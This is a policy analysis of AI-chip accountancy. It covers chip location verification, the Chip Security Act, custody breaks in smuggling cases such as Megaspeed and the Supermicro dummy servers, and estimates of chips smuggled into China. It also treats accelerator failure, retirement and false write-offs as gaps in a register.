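A chip's location doesn't show an inspector who is using it or for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as matters that need separate checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated installations that outsiders can't easily see into. This seems a better objection to drawing conclusions from a chip's location than to requesting a signed response from the chip.

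The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, points out that ping-based verification would reveal a chip's approximate region but not its data or computations. Supporters of tracking present this as an advantage, and it should reassure many owners. But it also means that a chip could answer every message from its registered address while running unlicensed AI systems.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

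Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips, already does part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and workload. The chip can also supply a signed statement about its condition, which an Nvidia service compares with reference values to confirm that the device is genuine (Antipov (2026), in *Маячок в видеокарте?*). The program only reads data and can't switch a chip off.

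On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and said it would continue to check some sites in person. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were equivalent to two or three H100s, they would be only about 1% of what Nvidia makes in a year.

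Antipov reports that signed statements are available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the many H100s and H200s still in use can send readings but can't prove their identity this way. Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how the tool determines location. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story about an early version, said it would use time delay and the chips' security features. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether the tool would meet CSET's standard for security.

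Nvidia's main source of leverage is that customers want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A smuggler who already has enough chips has no such incentive, and neither does a second-hand buyer who never deals with Nvidia. Nvidia has not said when owners of chips already sold would have to join.

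### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips exported from the United States. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The revised version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips.

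The department would choose the mechanism, which could be ping-based verification or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an owner who could predict an inspection might move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. The department could fix the problem in its own rules, because periodic audits can still be unannounced.

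As of 5 December 2026, the act is not law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects look good, but the leaders have not yet released the final text.

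#### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who once designed chips as a particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately taken the opposite view. The magazine published his account on 12 November 2026 as *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this".

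Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated response-time verification on H100s. Less than three weeks after the article appeared, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. The March text also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, so it is hard to argue that the act requires the impossible.

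The criticism that such a system is untested is fairer, because nobody has yet shown that one works on millions of chips when some of their owners are trying to defeat it. The bill's toughest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online (Newsroom America), so a smuggler would start by keeping the chip offline.

The bill's scope is a larger problem for chip accountancy than its feasibility. The March text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not require anyone to verify the location of chips that stay in the United States.

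## Sale, shipping and resale

Most accelerators pass through several companies before they reach a user. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Lenovo builds the chips into servers, which it sells to a distributor, a reseller or a cloud company that rents out computing time. A few years later, the cloud company may replace the servers and sell the old ones to a second owner.

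Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Companies of this size buy in bulk and keep detailed inventories, so their chips should be fairly easy to track. The known smuggling cases mostly involve smaller, less familiar buyers.

### Where custody records break

Every company in the chain records its own purchases and sales, but no one has to combine these records into a single history for each chip. That history can be lost as early as the first sale. Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo described this as a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Epoch AI's *Diversion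 and resale* (2026) reports that the plea agreement indicates 1,776 H100s reached China.

In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors say the people behind it shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia in late 2024 and early 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Gerut also describes three people accused of inventing Thai customers so they could order 750 servers for $170 million. One company's compliance checks stopped that order, so private record-keeping does prevent some diversions.

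The next gap in the records often appears at a border. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes shipments that left Los Angeles labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their paperwork looked valid, and neither destination required a licence at the time. American records showed the goods' intended destination but not where they went next. Singapore had the same difficulty in 2025 with servers sent on to Malaysia. Its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his government did not know whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025).

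Smugglers can also disguise the goods. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

The United States has since closed part of this gap. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A licence records who was meant to receive the chips, but not whether the recipient still has them a year later.

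### Megaspeed as a material balance

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, is the closest thing to a public test of chip accountancy, because two outside parties produced separate figures for its imports and its inventory. Bloomberg used customs records to estimate how many Nvidia chips the company imported between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued the equipment there.

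| Term | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 0 | New company in 2023 |
| Receipts | at least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| Removals | 0 | None made public |
| Closing inventory | about 86,000 | Nvidia's catalogue |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | about 50,000 | |

The discrepancy is about 37% of receipts. Epoch AI values the 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion and counts them as roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes about 80% were B200s.

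As at a nuclear plant, the discrepancy doesn't show that anyone diverted chips. If Nvidia finished its catalogue before November, chips that arrived later would appear in receipts but not in the closing inventory. This could matter a good deal, since more than half of the imports were from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation (Thairath Online). Other chips might have been in storage, or Megaspeed might have sold them lawfully. A server that moved from a Malaysian site to an Indonesian one could also appear as an import in both countries' records.

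Converting servers to chips may have introduced errors too. Customs forms often describe servers or racks, so anyone counting chips has to work out how many each contained. Nvidia also produced its figure by converting servers and racks to an equivalent number of chips.

If the catalogue was complete and nothing had left, the customs figure would have to be 58% too high to account for the whole gap. If the chips were in storage in servers of eight, 6,250 servers would be idle. A company might accept that for a few months while it waited for electricity, but leaving $1.7 billion of equipment unused would be expensive because it loses value quickly. A combination of late deliveries, double counting and storage seems more plausible than any one of them, though nobody has published the records needed to check.

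Nvidia had said by December 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026) and has announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers (PBS News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). Crypto News Navigator, a less reliable source that reposts news, reports that a spokesperson also said its services were permitted cloud activity. Megaspeed rented chips to the Chinese company Alibaba at sites outside China, which American rules allowed. These rentals would explain who was using the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, but they don't account for the other 50,000 chips.

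The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation, but its November 2026 statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and gave no count from the inspection. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

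An accountant with a register could settle much of this in a few days. Megaspeed would have to account for 50,000 chips by serial number, rather than explain a difference between two estimates, and any chip that had crossed two borders would be counted only once.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest criminal case involves servers made by Supermicro, an American company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which prosecutors made public in March 2026. They allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, worked with Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker, to send servers to China without a licence.

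According to the indictment, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

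Some of that $2.5 billion of servers may not have reached China. The indictment gives a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. It also alleges that the conspirators diverted most of the servers Company-1 ordered at their direction, so Epoch AI assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It estimates that the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

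According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an audit (EconoTimes). Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China. If each server was supposed to contain eight chips, the audit would have confirmed nearly 17,000 chips that were not there.

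Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again at a Commerce Department inspection. A camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies, which would have produced a MUF of zero in any check of the labels alone.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to give evidence if prosecutors ask for it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro, which said it was cooperating and had placed Liaw and Chang on leave (Fortune (2026)). Nvidia said diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because it does not service diverted systems (CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). The lack of support probably makes smuggled chips less valuable, particularly in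 large clusters, but buyers were evidently still willing to pay for them.

### Trade records as shipper-receiver differences

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries usually both record them. Economists call a comparison of the two records mirror statistics. The comparison is like the shipper-receiver difference at a nuclear plant, except that the figures cover a whole country's trade and are usually in dollars.

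China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI). At a nuclear plant, the usual worry is that the recipient has measured less than the sender shipped. Here the recipient recorded $3.2 billion more, which suggests that large shipments left Malaysia under another description or destination, or without appearing in its export figures.

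Selling these chips is legal in China, so an importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs than an exporter has to lie to Malaysian customs. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its officers found 72 AI servers, worth about $13 million and declared as computer parts, in an airport free trade zone (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. If such shipments had got through and the importer had declared them accurately, they would have added to this kind of gap.

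However, lawful trade can produce the same pattern. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends it on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. This is a serious possibility because Malaysia makes servers as well as forwarding them. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles servers there.

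Differences in valuation matter less. Import figures usually include freight and insurance costs, which export figures leave out. Even if these costs added 10% to the value of every server, they would explain less than $0.4 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January can also be counted in different years, but this should have little effect on a two-year total unless trade was growing very quickly.

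Customs categories are a more basic limitation. World Trade Atlas warns that the codes for processors and computers are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Some of the $3.8 billion may have been ordinary servers, or servers containing chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Analysts would need records of individual shipments through Hong Kong and Singapore to know how much of the gap is smuggling. Without those records, the $3 billion figure is reason to investigate further but not a reliable estimate of smuggling.

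Other receiving records can be more specific than a national total in dollars. Chinese tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices name models that an investigator could compare with the manufacturers' sales, but they don't show how the servers entered the country.

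### The market for working chips

A working accelerator can be resold many times. An American cloud company may sell old servers to a broker, who sells them to a smaller firm, and no general register records either sale. If a future register required owners to report each resale, and they reported 90% of them, it would have an unbroken history for only 73% of chips resold three times, even if nobody had smuggled any.

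The best evidence about how these sales work comes from China, where traders deal fairly openly in new and used chips. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number and heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one for about 2,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found 132 online listings for controlled chips that December (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The advertised stock came to roughly 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may also have advertised the same chips.

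The Financial Times reported that traders sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China over three months in 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. A rack of B200s cost about $489,000 there, a premium of around 50% (PC Gamer). A premium that large gives any owner outside China, even one who bought the chips honestly, a reason to sell to a buyer who asks for no paperwork.

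Chips that reach China may later be resold abroad. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Estimates of how many chips entered China may therefore overstate how many are there now.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

In April 2026, Epoch AI used two models to estimate total chip smuggling into China. Its diversion model starts with chips that left legitimate channels, and its resale model starts with sellers in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two models should give similar estimates. They cover only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

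#### From known cases to a total

The diversion model uses 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro account for half of this capacity, and those involving Megaspeed for another 39%. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips reached China, and that reporting in general is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.

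It then scales up to account for undiscovered cases. The median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25% of diverted computing capacity. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this detection rate, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

The model runs thousands of simulations, but a simple calculation comes close to its results. If we take the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, the known cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Then

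smuggled total ≈ 190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The model's median is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple calculation gives 190,000 at a rate of 80% and about 1.5 million at 10%. Nearly all of the interval's width therefore comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected.

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. These analogies are sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, which would require an independent way to find smuggled chips that went undetected.

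#### From sellers to a total

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, the same range CNAS used, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. The average is higher because a few very large sellers raise it.

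For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allows for annual sales rates of up to about 40,000 chips per seller during the H20 ban, because the Financial Times had found one company, Gate of the Era, selling nearly $400 million of chips. The model then adds chips that end users import themselves, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers whom reporters could find. The estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

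Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to the diversion side, and estimates a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing capacity.

This interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors differ, and some of the same cases appear in both estimates. Supermicro servers were also popular with the traders in the Financial Times investigation, so that report and the indictment may include some of the same hardware.

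### Other estimates from much the same evidence

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. It modelled shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and front companies that set up as real cloud providers and buy in larger volumes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* then estimated the total for both years. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

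| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | about 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS too, including the range for the number of sellers. All three relied heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, and CNAS and ChinaTalk gave Epoch AI feedback on its draft.

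The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. It also accounts for half of the alleged capacity in Epoch AI's database. If the court finds that far fewer servers reached China, both estimates should fall.

A smaller problem is that ChinaTalk's total counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower. With Epoch AI's conversion, the total would be closer to 415,000.

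C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used documents that the other estimates had not. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through companies without the usual credentials. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

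C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership and found owners who may have ties to China. This finding could be relevant to motive, but it doesn't help locate the missing chips.

The C4ADS figures are far smaller than the others. At around $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly named. The figures are good evidence that the trade continued and reached institutions with military links, but they don't show whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million. The Malaysian trade gap is more useful for estimating the total, because it doesn't depend on newspaper reports or a guess about detection. At the same price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips through one country, which is well within all these estimates.

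### What a register would have caught

Epoch AI's range implies that about 1% to 7% of the world's AI computing capacity had leaked into China by the end of 2025. If almost none of it came from the five largest owners, the central estimate equals about a tenth of all capacity owned by others. That is a very high rate of loss by the standards of nuclear material, and it happened despite export controls meant to prevent it.

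But Chinese customs officers seem to have recorded many of the smuggled servers, and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined an accounting agreement, so not all smuggled chips are hidden stock in the sense that matters for digital minds. The smuggling estimates also don't cover chips that never left the United States, where owners had no export rule to evade and nobody was looking for missing hardware.

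A register would have been most useful in cases where only the paperwork was false. Lenovo could have checked whether Hao Global was an approved holder, and an inspector could have asked to see the chips at the next stocktake. The registry of exported chips that Fist and Grunewald proposed would not have recorded Lenovo's sale to Hao Global, because both companies were in the United States. Removing Nvidia's labels in Houston would have done little to disguise the chips if inspectors identified them by the numbers in their dies.

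CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would provide much of the book inventory for chips abroad. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's database, so even a register limited to large buyers would have covered most of it.

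The Supermicro case also shows where bookkeeping would have failed. Company-1 could truthfully have reported receiving the servers and then falsely reported that it still had them, and Supermicro's records would have been consistent with both reports. An inspector would have had to switch on a few of the dummies or request a signed response from the chips to expose them, though testing one would have been enough if all 2,107 were replicas.

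The timing of inspections would also have mattered. At Epoch AI's prices, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 contained roughly 16,000 chips. An annual stocktake would have come too late to stop those shipments. A monthly one might have too, but it could still have prevented later sales, because Supermicro could have refused to ship more until Company-1 showed inspectors the first batch.

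Investigators could also start from the resale market by buying a few servers from Chinese traders and reading the die numbers. A register would show each chip's last declared holder and every other chip that holder claimed to have, so one purchase might expose the diversion of thousands of chips.

Very small sales would be much harder to catch. Epoch AI's database includes the case of a college student who carried six chips into China. Those chips might never have entered the register under the exemption Fist and Grunewald considered for purchases of eight or fewer.

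## Failure, repair, recycling and destruction

An owner can also remove a chip from the accounts by reporting that it has failed. If the report is false, a working chip is added to the hidden stock without creating any material unaccounted for (MUF), as with the 40 chips in the earlier data-centre example. A data centre that wrote off half its chips in a year would attract attention, so the number of working chips an owner can hide this way depends on how many failures an inspector would expect.

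### How often accelerators fail

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Together, these 220 faults amount to 1.3 per 100 accelerators over the 54 days, or about 9 per 100 a year at that rate.

A reported failure rate would equal the rate of permanent chip loss only if every fault had destroyed a different chip. Failure statistics often mix four kinds of event. An interruption stops the job but may leave the chip undamaged. A repairable fault keeps the chip out of service until it is reset, reseated or repaired. A permanent failure can't be repaired at a reasonable cost. In economic retirement, the owner removes a working chip because a newer one earns more.

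Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 accelerators with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Of the 678 interruptions it lists, 155 came from HBM and 50 from faulty computing circuits. If each server held eight chips, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days to accumulate, and there would be about 3 HBM and computing faults per 100 chips a year. The engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, so the number of faults can be several times the number of faulty machines.

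Restarting the job often resolves a failure. For example, a memory error may crash the program but leave the rest of the chip's memory usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study of 256 accelerators, restarts could resolve 73% of failures.

Other faults take longer to clear. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 accelerators, over 855 days. A fault in an accelerator's control processor required rebooting the whole server, which took 23 hours in one case. The chips can replace a damaged row of memory with a spare, and staff replaced a chip only when this failed repeatedly.

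Operators can easily mistake a working part for a dead one. On Blue Waters, an older Illinois supercomputer, the supplier Cray at first replaced every CPU that seemed to fail. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that later tests cleared most of them. Of 1,525 CPU faults, only 140 involved a dead CPU. Nearly a third of the faults in the machine's Nvidia accelerators required a replacement, but that came to only 123 of more than 4,200 accelerators in eight years, or about 0.4% a year.

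Oak Ridge National Laboratory had to replace about half of the accelerators in its Titan supercomputer, which were the same model as those in Blue Waters and largely from the same manufacturing batch. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues put the number at 9,500 of 18,688 by July 2017 in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. The defect was on the card, not in the chip, and heat made it worse. Many of the 9,500 had probably not failed when they were replaced, because the laboratory was replacing the cards that Nvidia expected to fail next. An auditor would have seen thousands of cards written off, most of which still contained working chips.

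New hardware seems to fail most often soon after installation. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that operators have to remove about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after deployment. Some only need plugging back in, while others go back to Nvidia or its partners. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that one cluster's daily failure rate was cut from 2% to 0.1%, and that machines which have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

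None of these figures measures how often modern accelerators fail permanently. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to several percent a year, so a dishonest owner could report many working accelerators as failed without the reported rate looking implausible.

### Service life

Accelerators probably last longer than three years, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. It traced the popular claim that they last three years at most under heavy use to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, and found better evidence against it. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. In the coolest part of Titan's cabinets, more than 95% of accelerators survived three years, and in the best positions more than 90% survived six.

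Microsoft announced the retirement of three early types of accelerator from its cloud in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch, according to IP Carrier (2025). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, says that chips Nvidia shipped six years ago are still running at full utilisation (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). Kress has an interest in saying so, but her claim fits the other evidence.

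A chip may become unprofitable to run long before it fails. The largest cloud companies spread a chip's cost over five or six years, and Amazon shortened this period for some equipment from six years to five in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. An analysis reported by Fortune (2026) estimates the economic life at about three years. The research firm Alpine Macro argued against such short estimates in Fortune (2025), because older chips remain useful for running models, where using more chips can often make up for lower speed.

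Events so far have supported Alpine Macro's view. Patel had seen AI companies sign contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a cost of about $1.40 an hour to deploy them. Patel thought an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier.

A register that automatically dropped chips after three or five years would mostly write off working ones. Owners could also retire many more chips than fail. If they replaced every chip after six years, a steady stock of 10 million would lose about 1.7 million a year, nearly all of them still working. Many of these would go to the second-hand market.

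### Where a failed chip goes

Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a chip that fails in that time, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The return of the failed chip should be recorded in the accounts as an ordinary shipment, and the replacement should be entered under its own number. The depot that receives the returned chip also needs to be a material balance area, because staff there might find nothing wrong with the chip, repair it, or strip it for parts.

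Retired machines can supply parts for years. When Cray no longer stocked replacement parts for Blue Waters, it brought in several complete racks that other customers had retired and kept them at the site for spares. If those customers had recorded the racks as scrapped, their records would have been wrong for every processor that still worked.

#### Repair workshops in China

Nvidia can't legally repair its restricted chips in China, so other companies do. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small firms offering repairs, mainly for H100s and A100s. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the chip's original price.

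The workshops did testing, repaired circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts. Their customers evidently found it workable to use restricted products without Nvidia's approved support, though Nvidia called this "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

The volume of repairs also gives a rough check on the smuggling estimates. At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. If 5% of chips needed repair annually, that many repairs would require a stock of about 168,000 chips. Some of these would be A100s that Chinese companies bought legally before the 2022 ban, and the firms may not have been working at capacity. Still, the figure is consistent with estimates of several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

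#### Salvage and scrap

A workshop can save a processor whose board is beyond repair by moving it to a new board. Chinese workshops do this with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, using new boards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. An H100's memory is inside the package, so a workshop would have to move the whole package, along with the number stored in the die's fuses. Replacing a single HBM stack would be much harder, though the alleged shipments of non-functional chips to China suggest that failed packages may be worth stripping for their memory.

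Equipment that nobody wants to repair or strip for parts becomes electronic waste. The United Nations' 2024 *Global E-waste Monitor* found that the world produced 62 million tonnes of it in 2022, of which only 22.3% was documented as collected and recycled. Data centres probably recycle a larger share than households, because they dispose of equipment in bulk through contractors. A chip in landfill is probably lost for good, but without a record nobody can tell whether a chip ended up there or a scrap dealer picked it out and sold it.

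Even a large, closely regulated company can lose control of its disposals. To get rid of old servers and hard drives, Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2022 that the movers had sold thousands of the devices, some of which ended up on an internet auction site. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site, puts the bank's fines and settlements over its decommissioning failures at $155 million. The bank was liable because the devices held customer data. An accelerator normally keeps no data once its power is off, so its owner has less reason to check what the contractor did with it.

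### False write-offs

If a register covers 10 million accelerators and owners report that 5% fail each year, they write off 500,000 chips a year. If one in ten of those reports is false, 50,000 working chips are removed from the register each year, enough for 3,125 clusters of 16. After five years, the register would be missing 250,000 working chips, minus any that had since failed.

Even more working chips could leave the accounts through honest reports. If owners sold the other 450,000 chips as scrap and workshops got one in five working again, that would be another 90,000 a year. The one-in-five rate is only an illustration, but about nine in ten suspect processors at Blue Waters passed their tests.

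#### Comparing sites

An inspector could look for sites that report unusually many failures. At a site with 20,000 chips, 900 might fail in a year, a rate of 4.5%, while the operator falsely reports 100 more. If every site had the same true failure rate, chance would typically shift the number of failures by only about 29, so the extra 100 would stand out.

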